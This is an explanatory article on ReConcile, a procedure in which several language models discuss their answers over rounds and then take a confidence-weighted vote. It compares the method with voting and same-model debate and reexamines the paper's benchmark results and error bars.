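# ReConcile and multi-model consensus: when discussion among language models beats voting

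## Asking several models, voting, and letting them discuss

A large language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer. It may answer the same question differently the next time, and another model may give a third answer. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to use this variety. The simplest method is to collect several answers and take the most frequent one. A more elaborate method lets the models read one another's answers and revise their own before the vote.

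In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had three models from different companies answer a question, exchange reasons over a few rounds and then vote, a process they call a round table. The models, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2, are long out of date, but the procedure works with any others. Each participant in such a scheme is called an agent, whether it is a separate model or one of several copies of the same model.

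### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the selection of the next token as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly this choice favours high-scoring tokens. A token with score zᵢ has probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If there are two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as T approaches 0. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked, so a small early difference can grow into a different answer.

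Setting the temperature to 0 should eliminate this variation, but some remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

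Studies disagree about how much a model's answers vary at temperature 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that variation falls sharply and remains only on items where the model finds two options almost equally likely. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration thirty times. In a subset where it varied the temperature, scores spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. Its tasks involve much longer reasoning, so a single different token has more chance to change the result, which may fully explain the disagreement. Users can't control the temperature of some reasoning models. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. Answers from such models are therefore always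 random samples.

### A question to follow

Most of the procedures below rely on a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by including a few worked examples in the prompt. ReConcile just instructs the model to reason step by step. The steps themselves seem to improve the answer, since most of the benefit disappeared when Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer or print a row of dots instead. But a chain may not fully explain how the model reached its answer, which matters once other models read it as an argument.

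One example question in that paper is how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. The options are (a) 1156, (b) 1392, (c) 1480, (d) 1562 and (e) 1788. The nine one-digit numbers take 9 keystrokes, the ninety two-digit numbers take 180, and the 401 three-digit numbers take 1203, for a total of 1392, which is answer (b).

The question is easy to get wrong. Counting three keystrokes for every number gives 1500, and counting three for each two-digit number but the rest correctly gives 1482. Both totals are closest to option (c). Leaving out the two-digit numbers gives 1212, which is closest to (a). The model answers below are hypothetical and based on these mistakes.

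### Five procedures

A call sends one prompt to a model and returns one answer. Two calls are independent when neither prompt contains any of the other call's output.

The baseline is a single call to one model, which writes its chain of thought and then chooses a multiple-choice answer. Because sampling is random, the model might choose (b) on one call and wrongly choose (c) on another. With only one call, the user has no second answer to compare it with.

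Self-consistency repeats that call. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled forty answers per question from one model in their main experiments. A small program extracts what follows the words "The answer is" in each output, discards the reasoning and counts the answers. For answers a₁ to aₘ, the winner is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where the term is 1 if the i-th answer equals a and 0 otherwise. Five independent calls on the keystroke question might return b, c, b, a and b, so (b) would win with three votes. The method relies on different correct lines of reasoning reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. That could fail on this question, because two different mistakes both lead to (c).

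A mixed vote puts the question once to each of several different models and counts their answers in the same way. Again, no prompt includes an answer from another call, but the answers are independent only in that sense. Five samples from one model share everything the model has learned wrongly, and different models may still have learned some of the same errors. Three models can also give three different answers, in which case the vote needs a tie-break or unequal weights.

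Same-model discussion begins like self-consistency. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) usually uses three copies of one model, and each copy first answers alone. ReConcile calls these first answers round 0. Each copy then gets a new prompt that contains the other copies' responses, including their reasoning, and asks for an updated answer. All the copies revise at the same time, so these calls depend on round 0 but not on each other. Further rounds repeat this step with the latest answers.

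Suppose round 0 gave b, c, b. The copy that answered (c) now has two chains in its prompt that count the two-digit numbers correctly, and it may find its mistake. The other two copies now have a chain ending in 1482 in their prompts, and they may adopt that answer. A copy may also correct only part of its working in one round. In a worked example from Du and colleagues about gems in a treasure chest, one copy began with 225 while another had the correct 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy fixed some of its working and arrived at 560. It gave 595 only after another round.

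Many papers call this multi-agent debate, although Du and colleagues give no agent a side to defend. "Discussion" is a broader term for any procedure in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) distinguishes discussions in which each agent reads all the others' answers, sparse ones in which it reads only a few neighbours' answers, and centralised ones in which a single agent collects the responses and writes the update.

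ReConcile keeps the rounds of discussion but uses different models instead of copies of one model. It adds each model's stated confidence and a few persuasive human explanations to the prompts, and it chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by confidence. The models answer independently in round 0, and every later prompt includes all the models' previous answers. If the models already agree in round 0, ReConcile skips the discussion and returns the same answer as a vote among those models.

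### Other ways of combining models

Voting is an old idea in machine learning. An ensemble averages several numerical forecasts, or takes the majority among several classifiers, and gains accuracy to the extent that its members' errors cancel. Text is harder to combine because there is no obvious way to average two essays. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024), a survey, explains that a language model produces a sequence of tokens rather than a single label, as a classifier does, and that different models divide text into different vocabularies. Another survey, *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), sorts methods for combining models by whether the combining happens before the models write, while they write or afterwards.

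Combining models before they answer is called routing. A router predicts from the question which model will answer it best, or best for the money, and sends the question only to that model. The keystroke question might go to a model with a good record in arithmetic. A router can handle questions that have no discrete answer, but many routers are trained on records of which model got which question right, and those records are easiest to collect when answers are clearly right or wrong.

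Models can also be combined while they write, by merging their token probabilities. At each step, the program averages the models' distributions over the next token, chooses a token, and adds it to a text that all the models then continue. This works for essays as well as multiple-choice answers. It requires a way to match the models' vocabularies, for instance by taking their union, and Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, identify differences in tokenization as a frequent source of error. It also requires access to the token probabilities, while voting and discussion can work without them. The models are far from independent, since each continues a text that the others helped to choose.

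In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) rank and fuse finished responses. They collect responses from eleven models, use a small trained model to compare all 55 pairs, and pass the best three to another model, which writes a new response from them. They built it for open-ended instructions, where two good responses seldom match word for word and counting identical responses would be useless. The eleven models respond independently, and only the ranker and the fuser read their output, so none of the eleven revises its response.

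A cascade is a related method that costs less. It asks a cheap model first and a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. Some cascades judge doubt by asking the cheap model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree, so they again need answers that a program can compare.

Voting depends most on having discrete answers. Wang and colleagues limit self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of answers, but note that it could be extended with a good measure of whether two texts agree. Some later methods do something like this by choosing the response most similar to the rest. Besides voting on discrete answers, ReConcile uses them to group the agents' responses before each round and to stop when all the agents agree. Discussion itself doesn't require discrete answers, and Du and colleagues also applied it to short biographies of computer scientists.

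Papers disagree on whether discussion among models counts as an ensemble. *When to Ensemble* (2025) lists debate-style methods among ensembles that combine complete responses, alongside LLM-Blender. The survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues puts them under collaboration, a neighbouring field in which models have distinct roles and exchange their output. ReConcile fits neither category exactly, because its agents exchange output but all have the same role and finish by voting.

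### From Minsky to ReConcile

Du and colleagues and the ReConcile paper both refer to Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", a theory he developed with Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the early 1970s. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory partly to their work on a robot meant to build with children's blocks. No single method of seeing worked well alone, and Minsky concluded that "only a society of different types of processes could possibly suffice". *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) describes the mind as an organised society of communicating agents, each very simple by itself. Minsky published his book *The Society of Mind* in 1986.

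Discussion among language models only loosely resembles Minsky's societies of agents. Singh warns against picturing those societies as human communities, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialised. Minsky and Papert also thought most agents were too simple to understand one another's languages. By contrast, each language model in a discussion can answer the whole question alone, and the models exchange paragraphs of argument.

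Wang and colleagues developed self-consistency to get better answers from a single model. They called it a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from ensembles of separately trained models. The next year, Du and colleagues had several agents discuss their answers. The agents were copies of ChatGPT in nearly all experiments, though a small trial paired ChatGPT with Bard.

Chen, Saha and Bansal objected that copies of one model share the same training data and architecture, and therefore the same biases and gaps, so they can offer one another little outside criticism. They made teams of different models the default instead. This is arguably closer to what Minsky had in mind, since he insisted on different types of process.

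### Reading or only counting

Choi and colleagues treat voting as a special case of discussion. Let V be the vote. A mixed vote, or a vote among copies, returns V of the round 0 answers. A discussion returns V of the answers after T rounds in which the models read one another's answers and revise their own. Voting is the case T = 0, so any effect of discussion must appear as a difference between the two results.

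The keystroke question, whose correct answer is (b), shows how discussion and voting could differ. If two of three equally weighted agents answer (b) and one answers (c), the vote is already right. Convincing the third agent would not change the team's answer, but persuasive wrong reasoning could win over the other two and make it wrong. If one agent answers (b) and two answer (c), the vote is wrong, and discussion can correct it if the first agent's reasoning convinces at least one of the others. If all three answer (c), both methods give the wrong answer, because ReConcile stops as soon as the agents agree. Over a whole set of questions, discussion therefore improves on the initial vote only if it corrects more team answers than it spoils. It also uses extra model calls, which could have been used to collect more independent answers for a vote.

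## The ReConcile procedure, step by step

To run ReConcile, a user needs a question, two or more models, a limit on the number of discussion rounds and a small stock of solved examples, which Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. The procedure itself is a short loop:

1. In round 0, ask each model separately for an answer, an explanation and a number from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the answer is right.
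2. Compute a team answer by a weighted vote.
3. If all the models gave the same answer, or the last permitted round is over, return the team answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, send each model a discussion prompt with the whole team's latest answers, explanations and confidences. Collect the revised responses and go back to step 2.

The models' parameters never change, and the agents influence one another only through the text of their prompts. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) through Microsoft's Azure service and Claude 2 through its website. The model they called Bard was chat-bison-001, which Google offered to programmers. They set the temperature to 0.7 for ChatGPT and Bard and left Claude 2 at its default.

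### Finding the convincing samples

Only the convincing samples need to be prepared in advance. Each sample is specific to one model and contains a question, the correct answer and a human-written explanation that led the model to correct its wrong answer. To find samples for ChatGPT, the user asks it questions with known answers, keeps the ones it gets wrong, and asks each of these again with the human explanation in the prompt. If ChatGPT now answers correctly, the question becomes one of its samples. Chen and colleagues used four samples per model, or twelve for a team of three.

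The paper's examples come from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. One question is whether the tongue is part of a creature's head. ChatGPT placed the tongue in the mouth and listed the mouth as part of the head, but still answered no. The human explanation was that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head. With this explanation in its prompt, ChatGPT answered yes. Bard's example is about whether slime lilies and asparagus belong to different plant families. Bard had put slime lilies in the wrong family, and the human explanation named the right one.

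So an explanation may convince a model by repairing an inference, as in the tongue example, or by supplying a missing fact, as in the lilies example, and the selection test accepts both. The test can't show whether a model would resist an equally fluent but false explanation, because the human explanations support the correct answer. And since sampling is random, a model may correct itself on the second attempt by chance.

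The test requires questions with both known answers and human explanations, and many datasets have only the answers. Chen and colleagues had no explanations for their benchmark on understanding dates, so they ran ReConcile on it without samples. Samples also become harder to find as models improve. If a model gets 30% of questions wrong and the human explanation corrects half of those errors, finding four samples takes about 27 questions on average. With a 3% error rate, it takes about 267.

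### The first prompt

In round 0, each agent receives the question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request to state how likely its answer is to be right, from 0.0 to 1.0. Chen and colleagues call this prompt zero-shot in their main text, meaning it contains no solved examples, but their appendix includes the convincing samples in both the prompt description and the algorithm.

The appendix is probably right. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues explain that their models' round 0 scores differ from their zero-shot scores because the round 0 prompt includes the samples. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival discussion method, includes the template used there to run ReConcile, and the template's first prompt also starts with the samples.

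The round 0 prompts already contain human explanations, which the prompts in an ordinary mixed vote lack. A fair test of what discussion adds should therefore give the vote the same first prompt.

A program also has to extract the answer and confidence from each response. The ReConcile template that Sun and colleagues print requires both but doesn't specify a layout. For their own method, they ask for three labelled fields (answer, explanation and confidence score), which are easier to extract. Anyone building ReConcile today would probably do the same.

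### The discussion prompt

If the agents disagree, each receives a longer prompt. In the template that Sun and colleagues print, the convincing samples and the question come first, followed by instructions to review the other agents' solutions "as additional information" and to give its own answer with step-by-step reasoning. The prompt also includes the instruction "Clearly state which point of view you agree or disagree with and why."

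The solutions follow, grouped by answer. Suppose two agents answered (b) to the keystroke question and one answered (c). The prompt says that two agents think the answer is (b) and gives both of their explanations, each with its stated confidence. It then does the same for the one agent that answered (c). Grouping makes it easier to see which agents agree, but it also means that an agent reads the size of the majority before the majority's arguments. The template has room for only one majority answer and one minority answer, so a builder has to allow for more groups on multiple-choice questions, where three agents can give three different answers.

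Chen and colleagues define the prompt as containing the previous responses of all the agents, including the one that receives it, although its wording refers to other agents. The template has no names in it, so the agent that answered (c) finds its own earlier solution, unlabeled, in the minority group.

The agents see the confidences exactly as stated, since Chen and colleagues rescale them only for the vote. They see only the previous round's responses, so the round 2 prompt leaves out the responses from round 0, and the prompt doesn't get longer with each round. Since the agents revise simultaneously, two of them could each adopt the other's answer and still disagree.

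The discussion prompt gives each agent only the other agents' convincing samples. With four samples per model, ChatGPT's prompt contains the eight explanations that corrected Bard and Claude 2. Chen and colleagues propose that an agent will argue more persuasively if its prompt includes explanations that corrected the other agents. For the first prompt, their algorithm lists the samples without excluding the agent's own, so a builder has to choose whether to include them. Using only the other agents' samples in both prompts seems to fit the purpose best.

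A simpler explanation is that the samples may improve an agent's own reasoning, even if it learns nothing about persuasion. Each sample consists of a question, an explanation and an answer, like the worked examples in Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts. As a control, Chen and colleagues also ran ReConcile with randomly chosen human explanations, which helped much less. They also noticed that agents kept their first opinions more often without samples. In one example, all three agents kept their original answers throughout and never reached the correct one.

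### Turning confidence into votes

At the end of each round, ReConcile adds up the weights of the agents behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The team answer for round r is

â⁽ʳ⁾ = argmaxₐ Σᵢ f(pᵢ⁽ʳ⁾) · 1(aᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ = a)

Here aᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is agent i's answer in that round and pᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is its stated confidence. The last term works as in the formula for self-consistency, and if f were 1 for every agent, the result would be a plain majority vote. ReConcile instead uses a step function, which Chen and colleagues call recalibration:

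| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 or more, but below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 or more, but below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6, but below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

This step is needed because language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, which leaves the raw numbers too close together to distinguish the agents. In a team of three, a vote weighted by raw confidence can settle a three-way split, but it can't overturn a two-to-one majority if both agents in the majority state at least 0.5. Their combined weight is then at least 1, and no single agent can exceed that. The table spreads the high values apart, so one agent at 0.95 outvotes two agents at 0.75, by 0.8 to 0.6.

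The weights are not really probabilities. A 10% chance that a yes/no answer is right would be strong evidence for the opposite answer, but ReConcile counts it as a small vote in favour. Still, Chen and colleagues report that the rescaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They chose the five values by comparing a few sets of weights. On the two benchmarks they list, every alternative, including a plain majority vote, scored within three percentage points of the chosen set. They decided against fitting a calibration model because it would need many more labelled questions.

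Sun and colleagues borrowed the recalibration step for their own method but changed the numbers. They lower confidence scores above 0.8 to 0.8 and raise those below 0.3 to 0.3. Their method uses confidence to help decide which agents read one another's answers, but does not weight the final vote.

The convincing samples can affect the weights too. One StrategyQA question asks whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old, and the dataset's answer is yes. Without samples, Bard compared the weight of the water with the weight of the child and answered yes at 0.7. With samples in its prompt, it compared volumes, concluded that the child would probably drown, and answered yes at 0.95. The second explanation is arguably worse, because the question is about crushing, but the weight of Bard's vote rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues found that samples tended to make all their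 agents more confident. Weighting votes by confidence may therefore favor a more assertive style as well as better reasoning.

### One question from start to finish

Another StrategyQA question is whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. The correct answer is yes. The following responses are hypothetical.

Agent A answers yes at 0.95, because the mountain is 3,776 metres high and the average depth of the sea is 1,752 metres. Agent B confuses the sea with the much deeper trench on Japan's Pacific side and answers no at 0.8. Agent C remembers neither figure and guesses no at 0.6. Three ways of counting these answers give two different results:

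| Vote in round 0 | Yes | No | Team answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 1 | 2 | No |
| Raw confidence | 0.95 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | No |
| ReConcile's weights | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | Yes |

The recalibrated vote narrowly gives the right answer here. If C's confidence had been 0.61 instead of 0.6, its weight would be 0.3 and the vote would be tied at 0.8 each. The formula has no rule for ties, so anyone implementing it has to add one. If B's confidence had been 0.9, "no" would have won by 0.9 to 0.8. Models usually state round numbers, and several of these lie on the table's boundaries, so small differences in stated confidence can change the result.

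The agents still disagree, so ReConcile starts a discussion round even though the team answer is already correct. Each agent reads that two agents answered no, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and one answered yes, with 0.95. After reading A's figure for the depth, B corrects its mistake about the body of water and answers yes at 0.85. C now has two numbers to compare and answers yes at 0.7. A again answers yes at 0.95.

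The weights are now 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so yes wins by 1.6 to 0. A plain majority gives 3 to 0 and raw confidence gives 2.5 to 0. Yes would win under any positive weights, because all three agents voted for it. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues place the weighted vote after all the agents have converged, but the weights can affect ReConcile's answer only if the agents still disagree after the last round.

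If A had instead switched to the other two's answer, ReConcile would have stopped with a unanimous wrong answer. The correct vote in round 0 would not have changed this, because each round's vote uses only that round's answers.

### When the discussion stops

The test for agreement compares the agents' answers but not their reasons. Chen and colleagues print two Claude 2 responses to the Mount Fuji question. The one prompted without convincing samples gives the average depth of the sea as 1,752 metres, and the one prompted with them gives about 3,742 metres. At most one of these figures can be right, but both responses answer yes with 0.9 confidence. If two agents gave these responses in a discussion, they would count as agreeing, and neither would have a chance to detect the discrepancy.

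If the agents still disagree at the round limit, the discussion ends and the weighted vote decides the answer. This may be rare. Sun and colleagues ran ReConcile with five small models on eight benchmarks and allowed up to five rounds. On average, all five models agreed on 94% of questions after three rounds and on almost 99% after five.

### Counting the calls

With n agents and T rounds of discussion, a question takes n(1 + T) calls. For three agents, Chen and colleagues list three calls if the agents agree in round 0, six if they agree after one round of discussion, and nine after two. But they also describe up to three rounds of discussion and include a round 3 in their results, so the longest run takes twelve calls, counting round 0. To stay within nine calls, a builder has to limit discussion to two rounds.

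The word "round" causes the same difficulty elsewhere. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran ReConcile with four models for three rounds, or twelve calls per question. They count the independent answers as the first round, so the models discuss only twice.

The average number of model calls per question depends on how often the agents agree early. Suppose three agents agree in round 0 on half of the questions, after one round of discussion on another quarter, and after two rounds on the rest. The average is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25 calls per question. The agents can respond in parallel within a round, but the next round can't start until the slowest agent finishes.

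The number of calls does not fully measure how much computation ReConcile needs, because the later prompts are much longer than the first. In each round of discussion, each of the n agents reads n explanations, so the total is n², or nine for three agents and 25 for five. Parulekar and colleagues also took a plain vote over twelve independent answers from the same four models. The vote used about 15,800 tokens per question, while ReConcile used about 33,600 for the same number of calls. On a competition mathematics benchmark, Sun and colleagues measured an average input of about 6,600 tokens per model for ReConcile and about 1,300 for a vote.

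Both of these studies ran a simpler version of the original procedure. Parulekar and colleagues used prompts without convincing samples or grouped answers. Sun and colleagues kept both in their template but replaced the final weighted vote with a plain majority vote.

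## What ReConcile's own experiments show

Chen and colleagues tested ReConcile on four benchmarks in their first draft and on seven in the version published in 2024. They did most of their detailed analysis on StrategyQA. The others are CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), AQuA (algebra with answer options), a set of questions about working out dates, MATH (competition mathematics) and ANLI (deciding whether one statement follows from another). Calls to the models were expensive and limited in number, so Chen and colleagues mostly used a random 100 questions per benchmark and averaged at least three runs.

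The main team was ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. These are its scores, in percent, next to those of its rivals:

| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, one call | 67.3 | 66.0 | 73.7 | 44.7 | 67.7 |
| Bard, one call | 69.3 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| Claude 2, one call | 73.7 | 66.7 | 79.3 | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| Self-consistency with ChatGPT | 73.3 | 70.9 | 80.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
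| Best same-model discussion | 71.3 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| ReConcile | 79.0 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4, one call | 75.6 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 89.0 |

ReConcile beat the best same-model discussion on all five benchmarks, by margins ranging from 0.7 points on AQuA to 11.4 on date understanding. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report the largest of these gaps ("up to 11.4%").

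Same-model discussion was a weak baseline, though. Chen and colleagues had three copies of each model discuss their answers on each benchmark, and the copies scored higher than a single call to the same model in only six of the fifteen cases. With discussion, Claude 2's score fell from 79.3% to 70.7% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 75.3% on dates. ReConcile's lead on dates was 11.4 points over Claude 2 with discussion, but 8.0 points over a single call to Claude 2 and 5.4 points over Claude 2 with eight solved examples in its prompt, which scored 81.3%.

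The abstract also reports that ReConcile outperformed GPT-4, then a much stronger and more expensive model, on three benchmarks. It led by 3.4 points on StrategyQA, 1.4 on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 on AQuA, while GPT-4 did better on GSM8K and Date Understanding. GPT-4 was called only once per question.

### Self-consistency with the wrong model

A user with three models and money for extra calls could sample only the best one many times and vote on its answers. Chen and colleagues tested this method, self-consistency, only with ChatGPT, even though Claude 2 had the higher single-call score on all five benchmarks in the table, leading by almost 16 points on AQuA.

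Self-consistency still did well. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested it with nine samples, about as many calls as ReConcile makes in two rounds of discussion. It scored 85.7% on GSM8K, against ReConcile's 85.3%, and 62.7% on AQuA, against 66.0%. On date questions it scored only 70.3%, but a single call to Claude 2 scored more than eight points higher, so self-consistency's gap with ReConcile there mostly reflects the choice of model.

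ChatGPT's results in the main table give a rough idea of how the missing test might have gone. Self-consistency improved on a single ChatGPT call by 6.0 points on StrategyQA, 4.9 on CommonsenseQA, 7.0 on GSM8K, 9.3 on AQuA and 1.3 on dates. With the same gains, Claude 2 would have scored 79.7%, 71.6%, 86.3%, 69.6% and 80.0%, respectively. It would have been slightly ahead of ReConcile on three benchmarks and behind on two, by a large margin only on dates. Claude 2 might well have gained less, since a stronger model has fewer errors to correct. Even so, ReConcile's lead over voting is much less secure than its lead over same-model discussion.

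### How precise is a score on 100 questions?

A benchmark score estimates how well a method would do on all questions of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the score's standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. ReConcile scored 79% on 100 StrategyQA questions, so its standard error is about four points, and the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from about 71% to 87%. Even this interval may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks, and recommends other methods below a few hundred questions.

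Chen and colleagues report the score as 79.0 ± 1.6, where 1.6 is the spread between runs. This makes the score look more precise than it is, because it leaves out the variation that comes from which 100 questions were drawn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first kind of variation "prediction noise" and the second "data noise", and explains that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions cannot reveal the second.

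The variances from prediction noise and data noise add up to the total variance, so we can estimate how much the repeated runs helped. The total variance for one run is about 16.6 (the square of the standard error, in squared percentage points). If 1.6 is the standard deviation between runs, prediction noise accounts for 2.6 of this and data noise for the other 14.0. Averaging three runs divides the 2.6 by three but leaves the 14.0 unchanged, so the standard error falls from 4.1 points to 3.9.

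Comparisons between two methods can be more precise than the separate scores, because a question that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, which requires the individual answers. Chen and colleagues said in their draft that they were releasing their result logs, so someone could do this. Without the logs, Miller's formula still gives an approximate answer if one assumes a correlation between the two methods' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the value in one of his worked examples, the leads over the best same-model discussion look like this:

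| Benchmark | ReConcile's lead | Approximate standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| AQuA | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Dates | 11.4 | 3.9 |

Only the lead on dates is clearly larger than chance would explain. The leads on GSM8K and AQuA are indistinguishable from zero.

The results as a whole give more support. ReConcile also beat the best same-model discussion on MATH and ANLI, which makes seven wins out of seven. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 128 times. It's hard to believe this was all luck, even if the size of the advantage on any one benchmark is very uncertain.

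Chen and colleagues also ran ReConcile on two full test sets, where it scored 78.4% on StrategyQA and 84.5% on the other. The StrategyQA score is almost the same as the 79.0% on the small subset, so the subset was probably not unusually easy. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but Ai2, the research institute that hosts the StrategyQA dataset, lists 490 in the official test file. With that many, the standard error would be about 1.9 points.

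### Adding a stronger model or a specialist

In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues changed which models took part. When GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT, ReConcile scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, 12.1 points above a single call to GPT-4. They see this as a sign that a strong model can learn from weaker ones, and the draft adds that GPT-4's own accuracy rose by 10 points during the discussion.

Most of the improvement may have had little to do with the weaker models. Three copies of GPT-4 reached 83.7% through discussion, so 8.1 of the 12.1 points didn't require Bard or Claude 2. The mixed team scored another 4.0 points higher, a difference of about one standard error. Still, including two clearly weaker models didn't lower the score.

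A team that included LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 78.0% on StrategyQA, one point less than the original team. ReConcile therefore did not depend on three commercial services.

For MATH, the team was GPT-4, Claude 2 and DeepSeekMath, a small model trained on a large collection of mathematical web pages. DeepSeekMath alone solved 50.5% of the problems, GPT-4 alone solved 44.0%, and the three models together solved 58.3%. Chen and colleagues compare this with a discussion among copies of GPT-4, which solved 48.7%. Since DeepSeekMath alone did better than GPT-4 alone, a vote over several DeepSeekMath answers would have been a stronger baseline, and it would have taken little compute because the model is small.

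On ANLI, ReConcile scored 57.7%. The best single model had 51.3%, and same-model discussion again did worse than a single call, at 48.3%.

### Removing one part at a time

ReConcile differs from same-model discussion in several ways. To separate their effects, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time and measuring accuracy on StrategyQA again.

| Version of ReConcile | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
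|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.0 | |
| Three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2 | 6.8 |
| No convincing samples | 74.5 | 4.5 |
| Answers not grouped | 76.7 | 2.3 |
| No stated confidence | 77.7 | 1.3 |

Accuracy fell most when Chen and colleagues replaced the three different models with three copies of one model, even though they set the temperature high enough to make the copies' answers vary. They conclude that the diversity of the models is critical.

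That may be right, but the change also made the team weaker. ChatGPT had the lowest single-call score of the three models on StrategyQA, at 67.3%, while the average for the three was 70.1%. So up to 2.8 of the 6.8 points could come from losing two better models. Three copies of Claude 2 would have been a better control, because a mixed team that beat them could not have won by having stronger members. The ChatGPT team also scored slightly lower than self-consistency with ChatGPT, which reached 73.3%. With copies of a single model, then, ReConcile's use of samples, grouping and confidence did no better than counting independent answers.

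Chen and colleagues support their conclusion by measuring how similar the agents' responses were. They use BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal representation of their words. The average similarity was 0.874 for the three different models, 0.910 for three copies of ChatGPT and 0.940 for paraphrases of a single ChatGPT response. The three different models therefore gave the most varied responses as well as the most accurate. However, models from different companies have different writing styles, and two responses that are worded differently can still contain the same mistake.

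The convincing samples added 4.5 points. In the draft, Chen and colleagues reported that these samples beat ordinary human explanations by 4 points, which would mean that the ordinary explanations contributed very little. They found that the convincing samples generally helped same-model discussion too. Yet ReConcile's largest lead was on dates, where it had no samples, so the samples can't fully explain its success.

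Grouping and confidence had effects smaller than the standard error, and the results for confidence are not quite consistent. The ablation removed the confidence figures from the prompts and replaced the weighted vote with a simple majority, and it scored 77.7%. Another test changed only the vote and scored 77.1%. A third table gives 76% for a majority vote. The version without confidence figures scored highest of the three, most likely because of noise. Picking the single most confident agent's answer scored 74.7%, so confidence alone was a poor substitute for counting votes.

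### From one round to the next

The scores so far don't separate what the discussion added from what a vote among the three models would have achieved anyway. For that, the most useful results are the accuracies after each round, which Chen and colleagues give for StrategyQA:

| Round | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Team vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
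| 2 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

Before any discussion, the weighted vote was only 0.6 points better than Claude 2 alone. Two rounds of discussion added 4.7 points, and every agent ended up more accurate than it began. Bard gained 6.0 points in the first round and was briefly ahead of the team, whereas ChatGPT hardly changed until the second. The third round made no real difference, and the 79.0% in the main results is the score from round 2.

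These are net changes. A gain of five questions in a hundred could mean that the discussion corrected six team answers and spoiled one, or that it corrected fifteen and spoiled ten. The second case would be much weaker evidence, because the standard error of the gain would be 5.0 points rather than 2.6, by Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

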